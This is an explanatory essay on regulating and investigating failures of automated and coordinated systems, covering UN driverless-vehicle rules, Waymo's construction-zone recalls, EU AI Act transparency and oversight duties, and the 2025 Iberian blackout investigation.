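A United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation will be number 185 in the UN's series of vehicle regulations. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks such rules, lists cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers among the vehicles covered. The regulation uses type approval, which means a national authority approves a vehicle model before it is sold. The United States is not a party to the treaty that underlies the regulation.

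The manufacturer must convince the approval authority with a safety case, and an auditor must examine how the manufacturer manages safety over the system's whole life. Manufacturers must also monitor and report on performance after the vehicles are on the road (UN News, 2026). These duties concern all vehicles with the system. Each individual vehicle must also carry a storage system that keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight.

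A working-group summary on GlobalAutoRegs describes two kinds of data that this storage should hold. One is a list of time-stamped events, such as when the system switched on or off, left its intended operating conditions, or fell back to a safe response. The other is a continuous series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information. According to GlobalAutoRegs, delegates amended the recording specifications shortly before adoption, so details of the final text may differ. In March 2026 the working group was still discussing whether and how to record near-misses.

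Time-stamped events would help investigate a failure like the one in Wuhan. If a hundred cars fell back to a safe stop within a minute, comparing their event lists would show it. The lists would help less with a failure like the one in San Francisco, because a car waiting for a reply from remote assistance may not have fallen back or left its operating conditions. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework.

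Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable for how a vehicle drives itself, and requires a licensed operator for vehicles with no responsible person on board. Withholding safety information from the authorities, or giving them false information, can be a crime, and the offence is more serious if somebody dies or is badly hurt. The Act also creates inspectors who can enter premises and take evidence. Like air accident investigators, they work to find out what happened and reduce future risk, without assigning blame.

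Inspectors with these powers would not have had to rely on a video call with Cruise. But most of the Act needs secondary legislation before it takes effect. In June 2025, the government said it planned to allow small driverless passenger pilots from spring 2026 and to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### IEEE 7001: grading transparency by audience

The rules above mostly serve regulators. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, is organized around the people who need the information. For each audience, it defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 (the most), each worded as a testable requirement. Designers can use the levels to specify what each audience will need, and assessors can use them to check what a finished system provides.

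Winfield and colleagues explain that the draft's lower levels for users consist of documentation and training. At higher levels, a user can ask the system why it just did something, or what it would do in a given situation. A separate scale for accident investigators covers the recording of events and decisions. A car could therefore score high for investigators and zero for passengers, a difference that a single overall score would hide. The passenger in Wuhan whose screen displayed an "abnormal" driving system had a transparency problem that even an excellent data recorder would not have solved.

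The standard grades what information a system can provide, but the company still decides whether to disclose it. Cruise's car recorded enough data for engineers to reconstruct its mistake, but in its first reports to NHTSA, Cruise left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Even if every car in a fleet received the highest grade, there might still be no record of the queue that connected them.

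### Waymo and the construction zones

In 2026 regulators dealt with a recurring fault in Waymo's cars without any published account of the software's reasoning. The first events in the company's recall filing, published by NHTSA, occurred in Phoenix in April, when its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made operational changes to improve how its cars responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again after incursions in the Bay Area on 18 May and described this step as voluntary, according to Quartz (2026).

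Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in the 17 June and 2 July versions of the recall form, both of which NHTSA published. The closest thing to a cause is in the description of the defect, where Waymo cites the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". These faults need different remedies, because better perception would help a car that doesn't recognise a row of cones but not one that recognises the cones and drives between them anyway, which needs different priorities. The description doesn't specify which fault occurred in which car.

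Waymo's filing for its December 2025 school-bus recall, also published by NHTSA, was a little more informative. It refers to features that Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, so engineers at least have a specific design choice to examine.

To address both possible construction-zone faults, Waymo updated its software to improve recognition, change the priorities, and slow cars that detected they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

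On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called these "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that nobody had been hurt on Route 101. But on 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard", and its spokesperson cited "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo then paused freeway service in its other markets too.

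The disagreement over whether the incursions are "isolated" or "recurring" is about what needs explaining. If each incursion is treated separately, three cars on one road in November look like a small lapse in a fleet that drives millions of miles. But if the report must explain why cars keep entering construction zones after the company changed their software, one more incursion is strong evidence that the fix was inadequate.

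The crash order would not have revealed this pattern, because Waymo reported no collision on Route 101 and its recall filing mentions none in the 13 earlier events. Other sources revealed it, including the company's defect filing and the DMV's oversight.

### Whether patterns of behaviour are enough

The DMV was able to act six days after the Burlingame incursions because the danger was the cars' behaviour near construction workers, which the authorities could establish without examining the software. If the DMV had first demanded an account of the system's reasoning, Waymo would have had to write it, and the department would have had trouble checking it. Judging behaviour also works equally well for learned software and fixed rules. NHTSA appears to favour this approach. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on assessing automated driving with objective, repeatable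 tests of behaviour and metrics that track safety outcomes.

This evidence is enough to justify taking cars off a road, but deciding when they may return is harder. Potter reports that the DMV wants Waymo to demonstrate that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. No test can include every way workers might arrange cones, signs and lorries. An engineer who knows whether the November cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and drove in anyway will know which arrangements to test most. Waymo's safety committee seems to have agreed that knowing the cause matters when it restricted freeway driving in May until it could identify the "root causes". Cars were in a closed lane again about four months after the software update, which suggests the company had missed a cause or fixed one incompletely, though the November incursions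 could also have had a new cause.

A more serious objection is that some failures do not appear in any single vehicle's record. Suppose a regulator examines fleets A, B and C after the feeder in the invented example trips. Each fleet's log would show that its controller responded to the low price as designed. Each fleet could also have a sound safety case showing that its chargers do not overheat or give anyone a shock. None would have a fault to report, because only their combined load tripped the feeder. The backlog during the blackout was likewise visible only across many cars' logs.

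This is an argument for changing the unit of observation, which regulators can do without asking how the driving software makes decisions. They could require companies to keep time-synchronised records of each car's software version and position, every request to remote assistance and the time of the reply, the number of staff on shift, and any instruction sent to the whole fleet. California's immobilisation reports are a start. Adding them up by place and hour could reveal a surge in stops while each one still looked minor.

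Failures that involve several companies would remain difficult to explain, because each company's safety case covers only its own system. If a Waymo car and a rival's car block each other at a junction, each company can truthfully report that its car stopped for an obstacle. Someone with access to both companies' records would have to combine the two accounts.

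## Output that operators can interpret: EU law and energy guidance

Staff on duty need to understand what a system is showing them while they can still act, whereas records help people investigate a failure afterwards. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, such as a grid company. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market.

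Output is therefore interpretable, in the Act's sense, if the deployer's staff understand it well enough to act on it properly. Suppose a program shows a control-room engineer the line "Feeder 12: 0.8". To interpret it, the engineer has to know that 0.8 is the estimated probability of an overload within half an hour, how often such estimates have been right, and that nobody tested the program on evenings with unusually low prices. The engineer can know all this without knowing why the figure is 0.8 rather than 0.3.

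The Act mostly doesn't address that last question. Article 13 requires the provider to describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose product has no such features doesn't have to describe any. A method that attributes the 0.8 to the weather and the price could help a provider comply, but the article doesn't require one.

### What the Act demands of a coordinated system

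Article 13 works mainly through the instructions for use, which must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger people, and the measures for human oversight. If fleet A's charging controller on the invented feeder were high-risk, its provider would arguably have to warn that other chargers may follow the same price and overload a shared line, since that is foreseeable. But the provider couldn't quantify the risk, because only the grid operator knows which other fleets use the feeder and how much they draw.

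Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it in a safe state. For a coordinated system, somebody has to work out what a safe state is for the whole group, because stopping may be safe for one car but cause an emergency when a hundred cars stop, as happened in Wuhan.

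A stop button may also control too little of the load to prevent a trip. If fleet C's overseer had halted C's charging, A and B would still have drawn 10 MW and tripped the 8 MW feeder. Halting only B would have left 9 MW. Only A's overseer could have prevented the trip by acting alone, but A's controller had no data showing that this was necessary.

Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty about awareness. Their point about context applies to control rooms, where the grid company, not the provider, decides how many alarms one engineer handles on a night shift.

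Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where a log must include, for example, when each use began and ended. It names no particular events for a grid controller. A strict regulator could argue that the price signal is a relevant event, but the article doesn't mention synchronised clocks or messages between systems.

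Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months of logs may not be enough to reveal a recurring problem. In San Francisco, for example, dispatchers had trouble with Waymo's hotline in June 2025, more than six months before the blackout.

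Under Article 26, a deployer that has reason to think a system may present a risk even when used as instructed must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. On the feeder, this duty would fall on the three fleet companies, but each sees only its own controller, which is working as instructed. The grid operator sees the total load but is not the deployer of any of the controllers, so the article gives it no duty to report them.

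### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies to grid systems yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to the amendment's preamble.

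According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law-firm briefing, listed systems sold before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if they are substantially modified after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are modified. A city's older traffic-light system might therefore have to comply while a private grid company's older, unmodified software would not.

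This exemption covers a type and model, so a provider that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. That makes sense if the risk lies in the design of each unit, but less sense for chargers, because every additional charger adds to the evening peak even if the design is unchanged.

### Road vehicles and the right to an explanation

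Under Article 86 of the Act, a person can ask the deployer of a listed high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies if the decision is based on the system's output and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The article excludes critical infrastructure, so it does not give this right to people who lose their electricity.

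Even without the exclusion, Article 86 would be little help to a household on the invented feeder, because a protective switch caused the outage and no deployer decided to cut that household off. The exclusion matters more if a grid company uses AI to choose which streets to disconnect during a shortage. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, with no exception for infrastructure. If that duty covers disconnections, residents could learn that AI had helped choose their street but would have no right under Article 86 to learn why.

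The gap is wider for road vehicles. Cars already need type approval under EU vehicle law, and the Act leaves most regulation of their AI to that law. Article 109 amends the vehicle rules to say that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI safety components in vehicles. Those requirements include Articles 12 to 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

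One approval procedure is simpler than two, and vehicle authorities know more about brakes and sensors than a general AI regulator does. But "taken into account" leaves the Commission free to adapt a requirement or perhaps leave it out. The 2026 amendment moves machinery to a similar arrangement, but it obliges the Commission to write the corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Article 109 sets no such deadline for cars. For now, Article 14 can apply directly to an AI system that adjusts the lights at a junction, but not to a driverless car.

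### Where the Commission draws the line

An AI system for critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the second condition can include systems that seem unrelated to safety. The amendment excludes systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or the non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

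On 19 May 2026, before the amendment, the Commission published its interpretation in the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The Commission's help pages still refer to a draft. The final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the compliance-software company Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

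According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing on the draft, the deployer must also be a "critical entity", a status that national authorities assign under a separate EU law. The same software can therefore be high-risk at a designated grid company and unregulated at a charging company without that status. Deployers do not have to tell the provider their status, although they can demand compliance when they buy.

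The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples on both sides of the line:

| What the AI system does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without triggering changes | No | Provides insights only |
| Detects heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | Yes | A missed object could lead to a collapse |
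| Forecasts energy demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Warns a grid control centre of a coming outage | No | One precaution among several, and staff decide what to do |
| Forecasts grid imbalances under human supervision | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Detects anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | Concerns critical functions |
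| Detects anomalies for operators to check, or for later improvements | No | Only enriches decision-making |

The traffic examples are easy to accept, because only one of the systems changes the lights. The outage warning is harder to accept. The Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage. A missed warning is more worrying, though, especially if staff have come to rely on the system. The bridge detector is also an extra precaution, which the Commission compares to an emergency button, yet the Commission counts a missed detection as a reason to classify it as high-risk. The different results may be justified because a collapsing bridge can kill people immediately and an outage usually doesn't, but the Commission doesn't give that reason.

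The two anomaly detectors are the hardest pair to distinguish. The distinction is partly sound, because a program that searches last year's data for ways to run the grid better is unlikely to cause immediate danger, while one that helps an engineer decide whether to shut down a line could. But the Commission also excludes from the high-risk category a detector used while the grid is operating if a human operator checks its findings. Human review can't distinguish the two, because the high-risk detector also supports human decisions.

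The draft guidelines undermine this use of human checking. In the general part on listed uses, the European Commission writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk. Human involvement can help a system qualify for a separate exemption, for example by helping to show that its task is merely preparatory, but McCann FitzGerald expects that exemption to be of little use for infrastructure. A better test would be whether staff would use the finding during an incident to decide on load, stability or shutdown. Under that test, a live detector would be high-risk even if an engineer looked at its findings first.

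Providers also have some influence over classification, because it depends on the purpose they state in their instructions and sales materials. The European Commission warns that a disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the marketing promotes a high-risk use. However, a provider could still use wording from the Commission's own example to describe a live detector as a tool for enriching decisions.

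### When no agent is a safety component alone

Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system if they form a larger one and their combined purpose or joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". This would prevent a provider from avoiding the Act by splitting a high-risk product into modules that look harmless. The rule would also cover AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. It would not cover parts that are genuinely separable and don't contribute to that purpose.

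Whether a charging system counts as high-risk depends on how its agents are connected and what purpose they serve. Suppose a designated grid company uses an AI dispatcher and thousands of controllers to keep a line within its limit. They share a protective purpose, so they would probably count as one high-risk system even though no single charger protects the line. If an electricity supplier runs the same equipment to save money by buying cheap power, the system could qualify only if its failure would endanger people and the supplier is a critical entity.

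The three fleets on the invented feeder would most likely fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, because rival companies run them and no one intended them to act together. The guidelines' wording fits two programs that jointly decide a benefits claim much better than three fleets whose loads add up on one feeder. It is also unclear whether "failure or malfunctioning" covers what happened, since every controller did what its makers intended. Some of the controllers may not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs. A charger with a fixed price threshold probably doesn't do that.

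The imbalance forecast in the Commission's list raises the same problem at the level of the whole grid. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead companies trading in the market, make the grid unstable and disrupt supply, but it excludes the forecast because the link to harm is not direct. However, a forecast that many companies follow could be a common cause of harm, and that harm would necessarily arise through their decisions. The amended definition of a safety component doesn't require a direct link, although a recital of the original Act supports a narrow reading for infrastructure. The final guidelines could settle this by stating whether harm that arises through other companies' reactions counts.

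Classifying every charger as high-risk would create an enormous amount of paperwork and still not show the combined load. Britain's random start delay deals with the shared timing directly, whether or not a charger uses AI. The weakness of the EU approach is that it groups agents by intended purpose, so agents that interact by accident have no common instructions, overseer or log. If a designated grid company used AI to watch the total load on the feeder and advise on shutdowns, the Act would cover that program but probably not the controllers that caused the overload.

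### What energy bodies ask

Energy regulators and security agencies address control rooms more specifically, but mostly through voluntary advice. In 2025 Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, issued AI guidance on governance, risk management and staff skills. The guidance describes good practice and creates no new obligations, but companies must still meet their licence conditions whether or not they use AI.

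In December 2025 the American and Australian cyber agencies, with partners in several other countries, published joint principles for AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The principles, which are also non-binding, advise operators to understand the risks of AI before adopting it, keep people involved in important decisions, and maintain safe fallbacks in case the AI fails. They list poor explainability among the risks, because staff may struggle to diagnose a fault in a system whose reasoning they can't follow. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions.

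In North America, the reliability organisation NERC has published an advisory white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations. Its reliability standards, however, are mandatory in the United States, and a utility that breaks one can face penalties whatever software its operators were using. The standards hold the utility responsible for the result but do not require the software's outputs to be explainable. They cover the high-voltage bulk power system, not local distribution, so a feeder like the one the three fleets share would normally fall outside them.

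## Root causes with many contributors in power grids

People need an explanation when a grid fails, whether or not the law counts any of the equipment as AI. The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut off more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal, and investigators spent almost a year working out why. The agents were separately owned power plants, protective devices and human operators. The devices followed fixed settings and programmed rules rather than learned behavior, and people made the other decisions.

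### Trigger, contributing factor and root cause

A trigger is the event that starts a failure. A contributing factor is a condition, decision or event that helped cause the failure or made it worse, though it might not have caused a collapse on its own. A root cause is an underlying reason whose correction would have prevented the failure. The last two definitions follow *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note by EPRI, an American research institute. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the research.

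In an example from EPRI, a tree touches a power line and trips it. Contributing factors might include delayed maintenance and unusually fast growth, and the root cause might be too little money for managing vegetation. Other trees could still trip the line after that one was cut down.

Many candidate root causes can meet the test "would have prevented the failure". On the invented feeder, a higher limit, a later start for fleet A, or a rule dividing the 8 MW among the fleets would each have prevented the trip. EPRI therefore has investigators ask why the system allowed the failure, which points to the missing rule rather than fleet A's start time. *Assessment And Reporting Guidance*, an incident-reporting guide, has investigators choose one direct cause, one root cause and up to three contributing causes. This makes incidents easy to count, but it forces a choice even when several corrections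 would have worked equally well. The North American reliability organisation NERC is more cautious. According to its *Attributes of a Quality Event Analysis Report* (2015), a good report identifies contributing causes and, only "if possible", a root cause.

### Voltage and reactive power

Grid equipment works within a limited range of voltages, and protective devices disconnect a plant when the voltage gets too high. Operators keep voltage within range by managing reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields in its equipment and does no useful work on average. Equipment that absorbs reactive power, such as a coil, lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it, such as a capacitor, raises the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that reactive power cannot travel far without causing large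 voltage differences, so each area needs its own supply.

A power line absorbs reactive power when it carries a heavy current and produces it when it is lightly loaded. Large conventional generators can automatically adjust how much they absorb. Grid operators also use shunt reactors, which are big coils that absorb a set amount. Spanish operators switch these reactors by hand.

In Spain, wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant that absorbed 20 units while generating 100 MW would absorb only 10 after cutting its output to 50 MW. This would raise the voltage, and the plant would not correct it.

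### How the grid collapsed

Power flows and voltages on the Spanish grid began to oscillate at 12:03 p.m. and again at 12:19. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final investigation report, traces the first oscillation to the electronic converters that connect wind and solar plants to the grid in one area of southern Spain. The second was a familiar pattern in which generators in Iberia swing against those in eastern Europe.

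Operators in Spain and France calmed both oscillations by reconnecting power lines and reducing exports to France. These measures also left each line more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within limits. Operators had disconnected some shunt reactors as well, because the voltage dipped during the oscillations. The rest took less than a minute and a half:

| Time | What happened |
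|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW for unknown reasons. Net demand on local grids rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnected. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW. |
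| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems started disconnecting customers. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France opened. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, stopped carrying power, and the collapse was complete. |

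Each plant that disconnected made further disconnections more likely, because it stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines that had carried its output more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage at other plants, whose protective devices then disconnected them too. Klaus Kaschnitz, one of the investigation's two leaders, put the point of no return at 12:33:18, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). That was 21 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected.

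Engineers had designed the automatic defences mainly for a shortage of generation, when disconnecting customers restores the balance between supply and demand. In this case, disconnecting them also removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further. But Bialek notes that leaving the customers connected would not have saved the grid.

Portugal's grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's transmission system at about 4 a.m. Several regions failed to restart from their own power plants and had to wait for neighbouring areas to re-energise them. Voice communications also failed at some generators and local grid companies.

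### Seven factors and no single root cause

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up an expert panel that published its final report on 20 March 2026. The panel found a combination of interacting factors, which ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of slides for journalists, arranges in a "root cause tree". The main ones involved different parties:

| Factor | Who set or operated it | The panel's recommendation |
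|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants did not adjust reactive power to the voltage. | Spanish rules required a fixed proportion. | Use voltage control wherever possible. |
| Several large conventional generators met their reactive-power target less than 75 per cent of the time. | Plant owners, under rules that set no required speed and no financial penalty | Regulators should monitor compliance and use incentives and penalties. |
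| About 42 per cent of shunt reactor capacity was not connected at 12:32. | Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator | Switch reactors automatically. |
| The main grid could run at up to 435 kV, close to or at the level where plants may disconnect. | Spanish rules | Keep to the European range of 380 to 420 kV. |
| Some plants disconnected at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, or without a delay. | Plant owners | Check the settings, and look into unexpected disconnections on ordinary days. |
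| Rooftop solar systems disconnected without grid operators being able to see it. | Many small owners, using manufacturers' equipment | Make small systems tolerate brief high voltage, and study their behaviour. |
| Measures against the oscillations raised the voltage. | Grid operators, responding to swings that some generators caused or failed to damp | Improve damping and detect oscillations earlier. |

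Some of these factors were breaches of the rules, but others resulted from following them. For example, Spanish regulations required solar plants to absorb less reactive power as their output fell. That output may have fallen because of a market schedule, which can change the output of many plants at once, much as the low price affects all three fleets on the invented feeder.

The root cause an investigator identifies depends on where they stop looking. Most branches of the panel's tree end at equipment, settings and technical rules. Bialek goes further and blames institutions, arguing that Spain focused more on adding renewable plants than on changing how it ran the grid. Bialek's answer fits EPRI's definition better, but an engineer can act on "these reactors need automatic switches" much sooner than on a criticism of national priorities.

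The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them. According to Bialek, Spain's Red Eléctrica started authorising renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025, five months before the panel published its analysis of the causes.

### Who investigated, and with what data

The panel had 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres, national regulators and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. Experts from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators, which the blackout had not affected, led the panel. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* page lists one expert from Red Eléctrica and three from CNMC, the Spanish regulator, among the members. EPRI holds that organisations involved in a blackout, and the regulators who approve the rules, should not normally be the main or only investigators. Putting outsiders in charge partly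 met this concern, but the power companies whose plants the panel examined had no seat on it.

The panel needed records from grid operators, the companies that run local distribution grids, and generators. In Portugal and France, the grid operators collected these records and passed them on in good time. In Spain, distribution companies and generators were reluctant to share theirs and cited confidentiality. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E asked the Spanish energy minister for help in a letter, *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), and promised to use the data only for the investigation.

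The panel could not identify why certain plants had disconnected before the collapse, because the owners said they had no fault recordings. Other data came from clocks that were not synchronized closely enough. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that the exact order of many events was hard to determine and that its list of disconnections might be incomplete. When three groups of plants disconnect within about 20 seconds and each disconnection raises the voltage for the next group, a clock error of one second can make an effect appear to come before its cause.

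European rules split the investigation into two phases. The factual report of 3 October 2025 covered the state of the system, the sequence of events and the restoration. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) explains that this report excluded analysis, root causes and recommendations. The facts were legally due by 28 October, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

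EPRI warns that investigators who have settled on a cause tend to favour the evidence for it, and that collecting data separately from interpreting it helps to prevent this. But separating the phases also left the public with an official timeline and no official explanation for more than five months, while the companies involved offered their own explanations.

### Testing the factors

The panel simulated the blackout under different conditions and found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep turning at the same speed, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe. Low inertia had seemed a likely cause because wind and solar plants provide little of it, and ruling it out required a counterfactual test. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British energy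 research centre UKERC, uses the panel's finding to rebut commentators who had blamed a lack of inertia.

Like Spain, Portugal had a lot of wind and solar power, but no Portuguese plants disconnected until the Spanish grid was already collapsing. Bialek takes this as evidence for letting renewable plants control voltage, as the larger ones in Portugal do. The comparison is helpful but doesn't isolate the effect of voltage control, because Portugal also had a lower voltage limit (420 kV rather than 435 kV).

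The panel called ineffective voltage control the "key phenomenon", but that phrase covers the renewable plants' fixed proportion, the conventional generators' weak performance and the slow reactors without ranking them. The panel's tree connects factors with arrows but doesn't weight them either. Ranking them would be difficult because they could substitute for one another. If the generators had absorbed more reactive power, the missing reactors would have mattered less, so a percentage for the reactors would depend on what the analyst assumed about the generators.

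### The dispute over blame

The panel left liability to the national authorities. The companies had begun arguing about it long before the panel finished.

Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained in June that voltage and frequency were within acceptable limits until 12:03. It attributed the trouble to oscillations triggered by possible faults inside a power plant, followed by three losses of generation through "defective trips". The operator also calculates how many conventional plants must run each day to control voltage. If those plants absorb less reactive power than the rules require, the grid can have too little voltage control even when the calculation is correct.

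The power companies blame that calculation. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, accused Red Eléctrica of running the grid with the lowest level of conventional generation of the year and ignoring repeated warnings about voltage control. EPRI likewise found that the number of scheduled plants able to control voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025, and it counted more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning.

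EPRI's sponsors had a stake in these findings, but the panel's account supports part of the criticism. A plant in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before the blackout. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, then decided after a security assessment that the plant did not need replacing for the rest of the day.

The Spanish government's June 2025 report on the Iberian blackout found that there was too little capacity to control voltage and that some plants had disconnected "in an apparently improper manner", according to Balkan Green Energy News. Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain* reported that the government placed much of the responsibility on Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company, for choosing the wrong mix of plants. Redeia disputed this.

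The panel's list of factors could not settle the argument, because each party can accept the full list and still point to what the others failed to do. Several parties could each have supplied the missing reactive power. Red Eléctrica could have scheduled another plant or switched its reactors sooner, the generators could have met their targets, and the authorities could have let renewable plants control voltage earlier.

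The evidence on individual plants can also be read in two ways. When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on the transmission side was 417.9 kV, well below Spain's limit. Red Eléctrica can call that a premature disconnection, but the owner could reply that the voltage was higher on the plant's side of the transformer. EPRI notes that fast changes on the 400 kV grid caused excessive voltage at the 220 kV level. A good fault recording would help settle such a dispute, but no such recording exists for some plants.

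Penalties require a breach of duty, which is different from a large contribution to the outcome. In April 2026 CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the big power companies. By December it had calculated the first proposed fines, for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the three cases classed as very serious include those against Redeia and Iberdrola. CNMC expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and Red Eléctrica's last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

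In October 2026 the regulator also criticised how Red Eléctrica had coordinated the restoration and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process, according to González (2026) in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*. In November it cut the operator's incentive payment for 2025 by 84 per cent. *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (Economía Digital, 2026) attributes the cut to forecasting errors and a sharp rise in the use of gas plants to stabilise the grid. The cut is therefore not evidence of who caused the blackout, though it does show the pressure on an operator whose critics object both to too few conventional plants and to the cost of running more.

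### The duty to investigate

An EU regulation on grid operation and its Incident Classification Scale require an expert panel for any incident at scale 2 or 3, the two highest levels. Blackouts are scale 3, so the European investigation of the 28 April 2025 blackout did not need a government order. The blackout also met the threshold for an investigation by the regional coordination centres, whose conclusions went into the panel's final report, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

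The scale measures consequences such as lost generation, lost load and separated grids, and is much less sensitive to causes. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, gives an example. Spain's voltage was more than 10 per cent above its nominal level for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations did not meet any of the criteria either. If the grid had narrowly avoided a blackout, the overvoltage and the oscillations, which most needed studying, would not have qualified for investigation on their own.

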